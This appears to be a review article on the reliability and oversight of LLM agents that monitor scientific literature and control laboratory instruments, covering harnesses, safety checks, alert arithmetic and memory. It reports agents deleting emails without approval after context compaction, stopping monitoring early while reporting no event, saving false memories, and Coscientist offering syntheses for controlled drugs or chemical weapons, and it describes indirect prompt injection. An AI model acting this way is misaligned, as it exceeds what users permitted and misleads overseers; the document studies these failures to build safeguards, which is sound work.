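# AI agents that monitor information sources and operate scientific instruments: reliability and oversight

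## What monitoring agents and instrument agents are

A large language model is a program that produces text. It becomes an *agent* when other software lets it choose actions in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, ordinary code carries the action out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Scientists use such agents for two different jobs. A *monitoring agent* repeatedly checks literature or online sources and reports what is new. An *instrument agent* sends commands that change the state of laboratory equipment, such as a microscope, a laser or a pipetting robot. In a *self-driving laboratory*, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out.

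Both kinds of agent can work for long stretches without anyone watching, so their reliability and oversight have become a subject of their own. Someone who relies on a monitoring agent's morning report cannot easily see what it left out. When an instrument agent sends a command to a microscope stage, the stage moves even if the command makes no sense.

### The agent loop

*Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a program in which the model is given a set of tools, chooses which to invoke, observes the results and repeats this until it has met the user's request. The model invokes a tool through a *tool call*, which consists of a function name and parameters of a fixed type, such as a stage position in millimetres. The *harness* is the software around the model that passes on the tool calls, returns the results and enforces permissions. According to Raschka's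 *Components of A Coding Agent*, it also manages the prompts and the stored state. The harness keeps the agent's memory in files or databases and adds their contents to the model's input when they are relevant.

Yuan and Ramanathan (2026), in *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, built a monitoring system for AxionLimits, a public collection of more than 600 dark-matter limits, which are curves showing what an experiment has ruled out. A single volunteer does most of the collection's upkeep. Every day, the system pulls new submissions from arXiv, the server where physicists post papers before peer review. A keyword filter thins the list, and a model classifies each remaining paper by whether it reports a measured limit or only a forecast. For a paper that qualifies, an agent gets the PDF, seven tools for reading files, running code and fetching source material,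 a time limit of 30 minutes and a nominal budget of $10. The agent chooses how to recover the curve. Other software turns the result into a proposed change to the collection, which waits for a human expert. The system stores its list of processed papers alongside the code, so each run starts where the last one ended.

Some monitoring tools have a much more limited loop. *MapHub* (Cao, Avestruz and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which a model compares the title, authors and abstract of each new astronomy preprint with a written portfolio of each participant's research and returns a relevance score from 0 to 100. It first scores the papers in batches of about 50, then rescores only those that score at least 10. The model does not choose any further action, so the people who wrote the fixed procedure have already made most of the decisions an agent would make for itself.

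A simple example of an instrument agent is the one described in *TEM Agent* by Wall, Pattison and colleagues (2025), who connected a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to an electron microscope at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A user asked it to keep focusing until the standard deviation of the image's pixel brightness was as high as possible. This is a rough measure of contrast, which tends to peak when an image is sharp. The model changed the focus in steps of 20 nanometres and took an image after each one. When the standard deviation fell, it went back one step and reported that it had found the best focus, with a maximum standard deviation of 1811.02. The imaging tool returned only a few numbers to the model instead of the image, because whole images had filled up its working context and it interpreted them poorly. When Wall and colleagues repeated the same request, the model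 proposed different sequences of actions.

### From the model to the device

Several programs connected that model to the microscope's lenses. The harness, Claude Code, ran on the user's laptop and sent tool calls to a server on a support computer with an internet connection. That server passed them over a local network to a second server on the microscope's control computer, which had no internet connection. The second server called the manufacturer's programming interface. Any such chain ends with a *driver*, which translates general commands into signals for one particular device, and the device controller, the electronics that set a voltage or turn a motor.

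Agents commonly reach instruments through a local server. dos Reis and Dravid (2026), in *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, explain that most manufacturers' interfaces load only inside the manufacturer's acquisition program, so an agent running elsewhere cannot call them directly. Many facilities also forbid outgoing connections from the instrument's computer.

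Synchrotrons, ring-shaped accelerators that produce intense X-rays, have more uniform software. At their experimental stations, called beamlines, a system named EPICS publishes every motor position and detector reading as a named value on the network. Ophyd wraps those values into Python objects, so motors and detectors accept the same basic commands, and Bluesky runs whole scans on these objects. Pandolfi and colleagues put their agent on top of this stack and let it reach hardware only through Ophyd, as does the graphical interface for human users. Bluesky also offers a queue server that manages permissions for both people and AI agents, according to *A modular framework for collaborative human-AI, multi-modal and multi-beamline synchrotron experiments* (2025).

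Harnesses increasingly connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026). A program that offers tools describes each one in a standard form, and any harness that follows the protocol can then call it. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on deployments at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron near Chicago. They advise keeping tools outside the harness, so that a laboratory can change either without rewriting the other. They also recommend coarse tools, such as a single tool that acquires an image at a given place, rather than separate calls for the motors, the shutter and the detector.

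A revision of the Model Context Protocol on July 28, 2026 removed sessions. Each request is now independent, and a server that needs to keep information between calls issues an explicit handle, which the model passes back as a parameter, according to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026). An instrument stays where the last command left it regardless of the protocol, so the record of who is using it and what position it is in should be kept in the server or a layer below it.

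Other standards predate agents. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares them and proposes a new protocol for communication between agents and instruments.

| Interface | Main territory | What it gives a program |
|---|---|---|
| SCPI | Oscilloscopes, power supplies and other electronic test equipment | Standard text commands, but no structured way to discover what a device can do |
| EPICS | Accelerators and beamlines | Named values to read and write over a network |
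| Ophyd and Bluesky | Beamlines | Devices as Python objects, and an engine that runs scans on them |
| SiLA 2 | Laboratory instruments | Typed descriptions of every command and automatic discovery, but no hazard classes and no exclusive booking |
| OPC UA with LADS | Industrial equipment, with an extension for laboratories | Models of devices, programs and results, but no means of composing new procedures at run time |
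| MCP | Any software that an agent may call | Tools with descriptions and typed inputs |

Zhu and colleagues object that the laboratory standards are designed for a client that already knows which command to send, while an agent starts from a goal and has to find out what the instrument can do. They also object that MCP treats everything as a tool call, although an instrument uses up samples, needs exclusive access, can hurt people and returns numbers that mean little without units and calibration. The gap between MCP and what instruments need is somewhat narrower than they suggest. dos Reis and Dravid wrote units and permitted ranges into the descriptions of ordinary MCP tools, because models often produce commands that are correct in form but physically absurd, such as a stage tilt of 95° or a negative exposure time. Their server rejects these commands before they reach any device software,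 but exclusive booking and calibration still need something more.

Many instruments have no programmable interface, so the agent works through the screen, receiving screenshots and sending mouse clicks and keystrokes. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Owl-AuraID 1.0*, argue that this is more than a stopgap, because much control software is closed, writing wrappers takes engineering resources that ordinary laboratories lack, and operators make many decisions by looking at live images. But a click is sent as a pair of screen coordinates, so a range check on the tool call cannot test the temperature or voltage being set, and protection has to come from the manufacturer's software or the device. *Embodied Science Agents* (2026) adds physical manipulation, in which a robot handles test tubes and beakers that have no digital interface. It describes a programmable device formally as offering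 functions *f*₁ to *f*ₘ. An instruction becomes a sequence of calls *f*(*θ*) with parameters *θ*, and running the sequence changes the device's state and returns an observation.

### Errors that people can correct, and errors that they cannot

On July 21, 2026, Yuan and Ramanathan's system extracted a limit from a preprint by the QUALIPHIDE experiment. The experimenters withdrew the preprint two days later. A companion program, which checks tracked papers every week for new versions and withdrawals, detected the withdrawal and proposed deleting the limit curve. A curator only had to accept or decline the proposal.

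An editor can easily correct a wrong summary, score or curve before anyone acts on it. After that, how hard the error is to undo depends on what people did with it. Yuan and Ramanathan warn that a wrong choice of physical convention shifts a limit by orders of magnitude and produces no error message. If a group had already designed a detector around such a curve, correcting the curve in the collection would not fix the detector.

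An agent that operates equipment can cause harm as soon as it executes an action. Zhu and colleagues propose that every instrument publish, for each action it can perform, whether the action is reversible and its safety class. Class S0 covers emergency stops, which are always allowed. S1 covers routine, reversible work. S2 covers actions that use up an irreplaceable sample or are costly or hard to reverse. S3 covers hazards such as lasers, high voltage and radiation.

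Sorting actions this way is harder than it looks. In the focusing example, the lens moved back one step easily, but that did not undo the sample's exposure to electrons. Electron beams damage samples, and Wall and colleagues note that scanning a smaller area while focusing reduces the electron dose. Focusing on a fragile sample could spoil what the user wanted to see, though the exposure would not matter for a tough one.

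A reviewer can check a monitoring agent's report after the agent has written it, but a command to an instrument has to pass *pre-execution checks* before it runs. Some commands also have to pass an *approval gate*, where they wait until a person permits them. Du and colleagues want harnesses to support such approval for any action that changes an instrument's state or cannot be undone. They also advise against relying on the agent to keep to physical boundaries. *Operating limits* and *interlocks* enforce those boundaries instead. Operating limits are fixed bounds on values such as temperature or position, enforced by software outside the model. Interlocks block an unsafe state whoever gave the command.

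### Reading a method and then running it

A single system can be both kinds of agent if it finds a procedure in the literature and carries it out. Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes reported an early case in *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (April 2023), using a system later known as Coscientist. Its planner could search the web, run calculations, look up hardware documentation and start an experiment. The chemists gave it a liquid-handling robot, a plate of reagents and the task of performing two standard carbon-coupling reactions, Suzuki and Sonogashira. The system searched the internet for proportions and conditions, picked the starting materials, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. The program used the wrong name for the heating module, which had been released after the model's training data ended. The system corrected the name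 after consulting the documentation, and the second version ran. Chemical analysis found the target products of both reactions.

A wrong module name is easy to catch because software rejects it, but an experiment would have run with a wrong concentration from a web page. In a separate planning exercise, the system proposed a route to aspartame whose product lacked a methyl group, and no program would have flagged the error. Its choice of starting materials for the coupling reactions also changed from run to run. Tracing such a result requires its *provenance*, the record of which source, version and passage each value came from.

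Boiko and colleagues also tested for misuse. The system offered a synthesis for four of 11 requests for controlled drugs or chemical weapons, then looked for documentation on how to carry it out. *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, argues that safeguards for scientific agents should take priority over more powerful capabilities. It divides an agent into a base model, planning, action, external tools, and memory and knowledge, and lists weaknesses such as false statements from the model, endless retries with a failing tool, too little supervision of tool use, and outdated or unreliable sources. It calls for training and licensing of users, audits of usage logs, better alignment of agents with human intent, and control over which tools an agent uses and how it interprets the results. The paper does not measure how often these weaknesses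 cause harm, but it describes a particular danger of agents that both monitor sources and operate instruments, which is that an unreliable source can lead to a physical action.

Some later designs limit what an agent can do if it misreads a method. Coscientist wrote the code that drove its robot, whereas the model that focused the Berkeley microscope could only call functions that Wall and colleagues had prepared. They designed each function so that even a misapplied call would not damage the microscope. This does little to protect a sample, or to prevent a conclusion based on the wrong settings.

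### What different kinds of evidence can show

*Design analysis* means reasoning from how the parts of a system fit together. It can show that a path to failure exists, or that a particular check blocks that path if the assumptions hold, but not how often failures occur. Zhu and colleagues argue for their protocol's benefits from its architecture and acknowledge that they have not validated them in practice.

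Frequencies come from *controlled tests*, which hold the task and the conditions fixed. One task in *WildClawBench* (2026) asks an agent for a digest of the computer-vision papers submitted to arXiv on February 25, 2026. Every agent gets the same papers, so the answers are comparable, but a test on a single date can't show whether an agent would still be running properly three months later. Tests of instrument control are similarly limited when they use simulators. *LabOSBench* (2026) uses browser versions of eight types of instrument. Dos Reis and Dravid, whose software passed all 120 of its hardware-independent tests, state that nobody can judge its performance on real hardware from these results. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) describes large test runs on a simulator followed by validation on an X-ray microscope.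 Even with that validation, as the title indicates, success may not carry over to unseen tasks.

A *developer's trial* on real equipment, such as the focusing experiment, proves that a system can work at least once with real noise and delays. But the developers also choose the task, the sample and often the measure of success. Cao and colleagues' monitoring test had the same problem, because the first author, who built the tool, rated papers for three of the five participants or groups.

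*Observation of use* means studying a system during ordinary work, where requests are untidy and people stop paying attention. It can reveal failures that no test designer thought of, but it misses whatever nobody recorded, and without a comparison group it seldom establishes what caused the failures. How much it reveals also depends on how widely the system's output is shared. A fixed-pipeline version of Yuan and Ramanathan's system has worked on the live arXiv feed since summer 2026, but they have kept all its proposals out of the public collection, so no physicist has yet had the chance to rely on a wrong one.

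## Design analysis of how a monitoring agent can miss, distort or stop

A monitoring agent repeatedly chooses sources, fetches what is new, compares it with a record of what it has already seen, removes duplicates and judges which items are relevant. It then summarises those items, ranks them by urgency, notifies someone and updates its memory. A relevant item reaches the reader only if it gets through every step, so losses compound. If each of four steps loses 5% of the relevant items that reach it, about 81% arrive. Most of these losses produce no error message, so each step needs its own check.

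### Choosing and fetching sources

A monitoring agent can miss papers before its model reads anything. In *LR-Robot*, Wei, Zheng and Wang (2026) describe a literature-review system that searches daily for new papers using keywords chosen at the start. In their trial on the pricing of financial options, a Scopus search returned 15,424 articles. They dropped 3,508 because information such as the abstract was missing, so the model never saw any relevant papers among them. Fixed keywords can also miss papers when a field adopts a new term. A team can find such gaps by comparing the agent's results with a list from another source, such as the references in a new review article. A list from the same database will have the same gaps.

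An agent can fail to retrieve a page's content even when the web server returns status code 200, which means that the request succeeded. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, fetched 10,307 addresses with a simple download program and found that about 21% of the pages returned with code 200 lacked their main content. The program had instead received an empty frame that only a browser can fill, a test for robots, a refusal or the site's home page. Among sources cited in a set of expert-checked answers, four document and publishing sites, including Springer and MDPI, accounted for 67% of the robot tests and refusals. An agent that follows scientific literature could therefore miss papers from the same publishers every day. All the requests came from one location, so the rates will differ elsewhere.

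Zhang used simple rules to detect these pages. A page was flagged if it had fewer than 930 characters of text, if a link to an inner page led to the home page, or if the page resembled what the site returned for a made-up address. On a reviewed sample, the rules caught 86% of the unusable pages and wrongly flagged 6% of the good ones. Most of the pages they missed were empty frames with enough menu text to pass the length test.

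A change of format is harder to notice. Many sites publish a feed, a machine-readable list of new items. If the publisher renames a field in it, a program that looks for the old name may return an empty list, just as it would on a day without news. In *PARIS*, Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) found a similar fault in their own literature-review system, where a scoring program fills in 0.5 without warning if a table does not have the expected format. A safer program stops with an error when an expected field is missing, and also requests an old item known to exist in the source.

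An unexpected count of zero can also suggest a fault, but only on a busy feed. If a feed averages 20 items a day and they arrive independently, the chance of an empty day is about two in a billion. A feed that averages one item a week will be empty in about 37% of weeks, so an empty week is almost no evidence of a fault.

Partial results can pass all of these tests. In one run, Cruz and colleagues found that an agent had captured only the first five or six records for most queries because its web tool cut the result pages short. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools for agents, adds that the software between an agent and a website can technically work while exposing only part of what the website offers. Many databases state how many records match a query, and comparing that total with the number received would have shown that records were missing.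 The comparison does not detect records that the database's own search misses.

### Remembering what was seen and removing duplicates

The agent needs a record of the items it has processed, and the timing of updates to that record matters. If the agent marks a paper as seen when it fetches it, then crashes before reporting it, the next run skips the paper and the reader never learns of it. If the agent marks the paper only after delivering the report, a crash between the two steps causes a repeated alert, which the reader can at least notice.

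Ordinary code should also check that the number of items fetched equals the sum of duplicates, rejections, reports and failures, because language models are unreliable at keeping track of items. In one run by Cruz and colleagues, four files gave the number of included papers as 114, 117, 125 and 123, and two accepted papers had been lost. Checking the totals reveals a lost paper, but not whether the agent was right to reject one.

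To remove duplicates, the agent has to decide when two records describe the same item. Cruz and colleagues compare the arXiv identifier first, because databases sometimes list the same preprint under different DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications). They then compare the DOI, and then the first 100 characters of the title. Matching by title can merge two different papers that share a title. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that a count of removed duplicates does not show how many of the removed records were unique, and that nobody can reverse a wrong merge without a log of which documents matched. Cruz and colleagues keep such a log and flag duplicates instead of deleting them.

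A filter that removes duplicate papers can also hide revisions. The second version of a preprint has the same arXiv identifier as the first, so the filter discards it as already seen. The updating program in PARIS retrieves only publications newer than the last search, so it misses changes to older papers. The agent therefore has to store the version used for each summary and revisit old items on a schedule, as the weekly check in the dark-matter system does. If a paper has changed or its authors have retracted it, the agent should mark every summary and memory entry that depends on it and tell the people who received the original report.

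Such checks can't catch a change until the next visit, and they can't detect an error that no author or journal has acknowledged. They also depend on retrieving the real page. Zhang tested whether web pages still supported claims they had once supported. When he counted every page that returned code 200 as the real page, 21.9% appeared to have lost their support. When he excluded unusable pages, 5.8% did. A version check that treats every code 200 response as the real page would therefore produce many false warnings.

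Five news sites may each rewrite the same university press release and publish it at a different address. Because no identifiers match, the agent reports that five sources agree. If each source has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, five independent sources would all be wrong once in 100,000 cases, but five rewrites of a release with that same chance of being false would all be wrong one time in ten. The agent should trace each article back to the study or release behind it and count those origins instead. This works only if the articles name their origin, and many do not.

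### The arithmetic of alerts

Relevant items are rare, so even a small error rate at the next step has a large effect. Suppose that 1,000 new items arrive each week and 10 of them are relevant. The agent finds 95% of the relevant items (its *recall*) and also reports 5% of the irrelevant ones (its false-alarm rate). It then reports 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 relevant items and 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 irrelevant ones a week. Its *precision*, the share of reported items that are relevant, is 9.5/59, or about 16%. It misses half a relevant item a week, or about 26 a year.

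In general, if a share *p* of all items is relevant, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With these numbers, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for half of the reported items to be relevant. If only one item in 1,000 were relevant, the same agent's precision would be about 2%.

An agent that scores each item reports those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the agent miss more relevant items. The table shows this trade-off for the same agent, assuming that the scores of relevant and irrelevant items follow two bell curves of equal width.

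| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Relevant items reported per week | Irrelevant items reported per week | Precision | Relevant items missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 83% | 1% | 8.3 | 9.9 | 46% | 87 |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% | 26 |
| Low | 99% | 17% | 9.9 | 166 | 6% | 5 |

The best threshold depends on how much harm a miss would do and how many alerts people can read carefully. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both misses and false alarms. That requires a classifier that better separates relevant items from irrelevant ones, for instance because it reads the full text or has clearer criteria. In the trial by Wei and colleagues, instructions written with experts raised one model's accuracy from 73% to 83%. A second, more careful check of the reported items can also remove false alarms, but it cannot recover items that the first check rejected.

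A loss of recall is hard to detect from the number of alerts. If the agent at the middle threshold stopped recognising any relevant items, its alerts would fall from about 59 a week to about 50. Chance typically moves the number of false alarms by about seven a week, so the drop would look like an ordinary quiet week. Rerunning the model is not a much better test. In the trial by Wei and colleagues, one model put 98% of papers in the same category on all three runs, but its average accuracy was 79%.

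### Finding out what the agent missed

A team can estimate an agent's recall by inserting *seeded test items*, which are already known to be relevant, and counting how many the agent reports. If the agent finds 20 out of 20, its true recall on such items could be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. To support a claim of at least 95% recall at the same confidence, the agent has to find 59 out of 59.

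The result also applies only to the kinds of item that the team inserted. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a detector for faulty runs of a system that extracts values from datasheets. The detector found all 50 faulty runs that the experimenters planted. But each planted fault removed exactly the tools whose use the detector checked, so the experimenters say that the perfect score does not extend to silent failures in general. A monitoring team that plants papers with obvious keywords would get a similarly misleading high score.

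Test items usually enter after the fetching step, because nobody should post a fake paper on arXiv. They therefore don't test source choice or fetching. Genuine older papers are easy to use, but the model may have been trained on them. The team also has to label the test items somewhere the model can't access, so that software can remove them before they reach a reader or the agent's memory.

*Random audits of rejected items*, in which a person reads a random sample of what the agent discarded, can find kinds of mistakes that nobody anticipated. With the middle threshold, the agent rejects about 941 items a week, including on average one relevant item every two weeks. A person who reads 100 of the rejected items each week would find a missed item about once every 19 weeks, so an audit of this size is nearly useless for distinguishing 95% recall from 97%.

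The audit is much better at catching a large drop in recall. If recall fell to 50%, the same audit would have about a 43% chance of finding a missed item in the first week and nearly a 90% chance within four weeks. Reading more of the items just below the threshold finds ordinary misjudgements sooner, but the team then has to weight the results before estimating recall. The team should keep some of the sample fully random, because a serious misunderstanding may lead the agent to give a relevant paper a very low score. Audits cannot find an item that the agent never fetched, and they depend on the auditor's own judgement of relevance.

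### Summarising, ranking and notifying

A summary can leave out a condition or present a tentative result as firm. The main design response is to link each statement to the passage that supports it, along with the source and version. Code can then check that the passage appears word for word in the stored original. The check needs the original because a quotation could match a paraphrase without appearing in the paper. In one PARIS run, the field meant for abstracts held paraphrases of 43 to 109 characters, and the later screening used those.

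A matching passage may still not support the claim beside it. In the other run, an automated reviewer confirmed that all 39 word-for-word quotations matched their sources but also found two overstated generalisations. Links do not reveal omissions either, because a caveat missing from the summary has no link.

The agent next decides what to report immediately. It may rank the retraction of a paper that a group is using below a dozen interesting new results. A fixed rule can cover known cases, for example by immediately reporting any retraction of a paper on the group's reference list, but unforeseen emergencies still depend on the model's ranking. Checking sources once a day also delays news by 12 hours on average. Hourly checks reduce the average delay to 30 minutes but require 24 times as many checks.

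*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for an agent to wait for an event, using 100 monitoring tasks on simulated websites. In the first, the agent chose how long to sleep between checks. In the second, ordinary code compared the page's text with an earlier copy every second and called the model only when something had changed. When the tasks took up to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 56 with the first method and 69 with the second, and the median cost per task fell from $4.65 to $0.48. Most failures with the first method happened because the agent stopped watching too early. In some of the shorter tasks, it stopped while reporting that the event had not happened.

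Twenty of the tasks describe an event that never occurs, and the agent passes these only if it watches until the end. A team testing its own agent also needs to include periods with no event, because an agent that always reports something would do well on a test made up only of relevant items.

An alert can also fail to arrive because a password has expired or a mail filter has caught it. Operators can test the whole path and measure the delay by planting an urgent item and having the recipient acknowledge the alert. This test shows that someone received the message, but not how carefully that person will read when there are dozens of alerts a week.

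### Lost instructions and false memories

Agents that run for long periods fill the model's input. The harness then asks a model to summarise the work so far and continues from the summary, which is called *compaction*. Summaries tend to keep the task but lose the conditions attached to it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but after compaction it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait.

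*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that summaries of real programming sessions omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In a separate test with three rules, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth, because each summary drew on the one before. Both results come from coding agents, but a monitoring agent depends on the same kinds of instruction, such as "ignore results without a control group" or "do not contact authors".

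The remedy is to keep standing instructions in a file and have the harness add them unchanged to every cycle. *Governance Decay* (2026) proposes a version of this called Constraint Pinning. Wang and colleagues stored such instructions separately from the summary and preserved more than 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary compaction. But an agent can still disobey an instruction it has. When Wang and colleagues repeated the email instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. A team can test for this with a seeded item that a standing instruction tells the agent to leave out.

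An agent's memory can also preserve false claims. *MemGuard* (2026) lists two errors an agent can make when writing to memory. The agent may fail to save a relevant fact, or it may save a weak inference as if it were established. A monitoring agent that makes the second error could record a preprint's "may reduce noise" as "reduces noise", and that note could then influence how it reads the next preprint. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule shapes an agent's later work, from which the agent draws the same rule and saves it again. *KEEPER* (2026) describes incorrect claims that persist as a model repeatedly rewrites its memory.

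An agent's memory can fill with false records without an attacker. In the experiment in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), the agent itself wrote every false record after the first step, in good faith, from what it had read, and false records came to make up 99% of the memory. The set-up was artificial, so the result shows that the process can go this far but doesn't establish how far it goes in working systems.

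Background monitoring makes such errors harder to trace. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, studied OpenClaw, a framework for personal agents that run continuously. In the January 2026 version they tested, the agent read outside sources in the same session in which it talked to its user. It could save a false claim from a social site, lose the record of its source and later present the claim as its own knowledge. The appearance that many others agreed influenced the agent most, which makes copied press releases even more dangerous.

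*ConsistencyGate* (2026) proposes checking each new memory against its source before saving it. Filters for relevance or novelty do not catch false statements, which can be as relevant and new as true ones. Each entry should also keep its provenance so that it can be removed if its source is retracted. A team can also periodically rebuild the notes from the original sources, which prevents old summaries from feeding new ones. These measures protect against the agent's own mistakes, but they will not detect a false claim that the agent copied accurately from its source.

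### Heartbeats, read-only access and untrusted text

A monitoring agent that has stopped looks the same as one with nothing to report. To tell them apart, the agent can send a regular signal, called a *heartbeat*, and a separate system can raise an alarm when the signal doesn't arrive. In OpenClaw, "heartbeat" instead means the timer that wakes the agent to check its sources. When the agent finds nothing that needs attention, OpenClaw by default hides its reply, so the user receives no message whether the agent found nothing or stopped working.

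A heartbeat that reports only "running" is not enough. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the usual checks on availability, speed and error rates show that a system answered, but not whether the answer was right. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a system for checking business documents in which one component reported "no findings generated" for every document, whether or not it contained errors. A useful heartbeat should state, for each source, when the agent last fetched it, how many items came back and the date of the newest one. These details would expose the broken feed described earlier, but not an agent that reads every item and misjudges it.

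*Read-only access* limits the damage when other protections fail. The agent in the email experiment needed to read messages to suggest deletions, but it did not need a tool to delete them. Without that tool, it could not have deleted any messages after losing the instruction. A monitoring agent still has to write to its own memory and send alerts, so it can still mislead people. Fetching a page can also leak private text, because the web address can carry that text to the site's owner. A list of permitted sites reduces that risk, but the agent will miss news that appears only elsewhere.

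The last protection is against *indirect prompt injection*, in which a web page or paper contains text written to manipulate the agent, such as an order to give the paper the highest score. The system should treat fetched text as data and never as instructions. The harness marks outside text as untrusted, and the model that reads it has no tools and can return only a few fixed fields, such as a score, a summary and a supporting passage. Ordinary code then decides what to do with those fields.

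The marking alone is weak, because the model receives its instructions and the fetched page as one stream of text and may follow the wrong part. The restriction on tools is stronger, because a successful injection can then distort a score or a summary but cannot make the agent send files or change its own instructions. Neither measure stops ordinary falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues hid no commands in their posts, but the false claims still misled the agents in up to 61% of cases.

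## Design analysis of the checks before an agent acts on equipment

A monitoring agent can do most of its work with read-only access, but an instrument agent has to send commands. The laboratory therefore has to place safeguards between those commands and the equipment.

Suppose an agent at an X-ray microscope asks to move the sample stage to 40 mm along one axis. The stage is at 25 mm and can travel from 0 to 50 mm. A detector sits on a movable arm, and when the arm is in, moving the stage beyond 30 mm drives the sample holder into the detector. This example is invented, but the same kinds of check apply to most equipment.

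### One command through ten checks

The first check establishes which agent sent the command, for whom it works and whether that person may use the instrument. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, built such checks around an instrument that separates a chemical mixture and identifies its components by mass. Their agent works with the permissions of the researcher who owns the project. The researcher must approve limits for the measurement campaign and separately switch on the agent's ability to act. When the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had switched on that ability, the software refused. The harness should attach the credentials itself, because a model can write any name into a message.

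Next, the software compares the command with a list of permitted commands. Zhu and colleagues propose safety classes in which moving the stage would usually count as routine and reversible, while opening the X-ray shutter would fall under stricter rules. A list of permitted commands is safer than a list of forbidden ones, which would have to include every dangerous command.

The software then checks units and operating limits. It rejects "40" without a unit and accepts 40 mm because the stage can travel that far. It would also accept 40 mm if the intended position were 40 micrometres, so the range check does not catch every unit error. A further rule could require a person to approve any single movement of more than 10 mm, which would include this 15 mm move to the 40 mm position.

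A position within the limits can still be dangerous, so the software also reads the device's current state. For example, it has to refuse a move to 40 mm when the detector arm is in. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a gate for laboratory robots that allows an action only if the call is well formed, fits the progress of the experiment and is physically feasible. The gate stops a robot from picking up a pH meter while its arm still holds a test tube. The state reading must also be recent. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks someone's calendar early in a conversation and should check it again before booking a meeting.

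Someone else could move the detector arm just after the software reads its position, so the software takes exclusive control of the instrument and then reads the state again. In Liu and colleagues' campaign, the device service twice blocked measurements because another session had control of the instrument. It later blocked another while someone was running the instrument directly from the manufacturer's program.

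The next check runs the command on a *digital twin*, a simulation that the software keeps updated to match the equipment. The simulation has to cover the whole path from 25 to 40 mm, because a collision can happen on the way to a safe position. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a digital twin that Google built for a pipetting robot. When an agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once, the simulator rejected the move because the tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long.

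After a command was rejected, the agent switched to mixing with seven tips, which caused an error that the simulator did not model. Concentrated dye coated the inside of the seven tips and washed out later, adding about 41% to the dye they delivered. The eighth tip, which had stayed dry, looked faulty because its readings were lower. The agent found the cause by leaving a different tip dry and seeing the low reading move to it. An agent's workaround for a rejected command can therefore need as much checking as the original command.

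The movement now waits for a person's approval because of its length. The approval should cover this exact command, so that nothing can change 40 mm to 45 mm afterwards. It should also expire, and the software has to repeat the state check after approval, because someone may have moved the arm in the meantime. VERID rechecks each block of commands against the live state just before running it. The protection from an approval gate still depends on how carefully the person reads the request.

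In Liu and colleagues' system, the researcher approves each campaign instead of each command. The approval covers the goal, the method, the sample volume, the permitted samples and a limit on injections, where one injection is one measurement of one sample. About 20 minutes after approving a campaign, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30 so that every sample would be measured. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly to the database, bypassing the approval step. Software should require separate approval for a change of limits.

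If all of this software fails, an interlock could still stop the stage. A switch at 30 mm would cut power to the stage motor whenever the detector arm is in. The switch needs its own sensor for the arm, because a fault in a sensor shared with the state check would defeat both protections. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, gives the example of pressure vessels, whose relief valves and rupture disks open even if the whole control system has failed.

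After the movement, the software confirms the result by measurement. A position sensor on the stage is better evidence than the motor's step count, which keeps rising even if a coupling slips. The experiment can still fail when the equipment has moved as commanded. In Liu and colleagues' campaign, the instrument measured two samples without producing usable data, and the agent flagged both as possible sample-transfer failures.

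Finally, the log records the request, the result of every check, the approval, the command that the device received and the measured outcome. The software should write the request to the log before the stage moves, so that there is a record of it if a crash occurs during the movement. The log should accept new entries but no changes to old ones.

Liu and colleagues' agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main workspace, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them. Three were identical repeats, three requested samples already in the queue, two tried to create a campaign that already existed, and two conflicted with another session's claim. One was made before the researcher had switched execution on, and one was made when the queue was full. The checks prevented wasted measurements and conflicts over the instrument. These cases provide little evidence about how the checks handle dangerous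 commands, because the agent never requested an unapproved method and the software did not test whether an experiment was chemically hazardous.

### Stopping an agent and continuing without it

A command can pass every check and still do harm if the agent repeats it. In Liu and colleagues' campaign, the researcher sent no message for 8 hours and 27 minutes while the agent submitted 13 samples. If an agent got stuck in a loop and took one X-ray exposure every ten seconds, it would take about 3,000 in that time. *Rate limits* cap the number of commands per minute, and a total budget caps the number per campaign.

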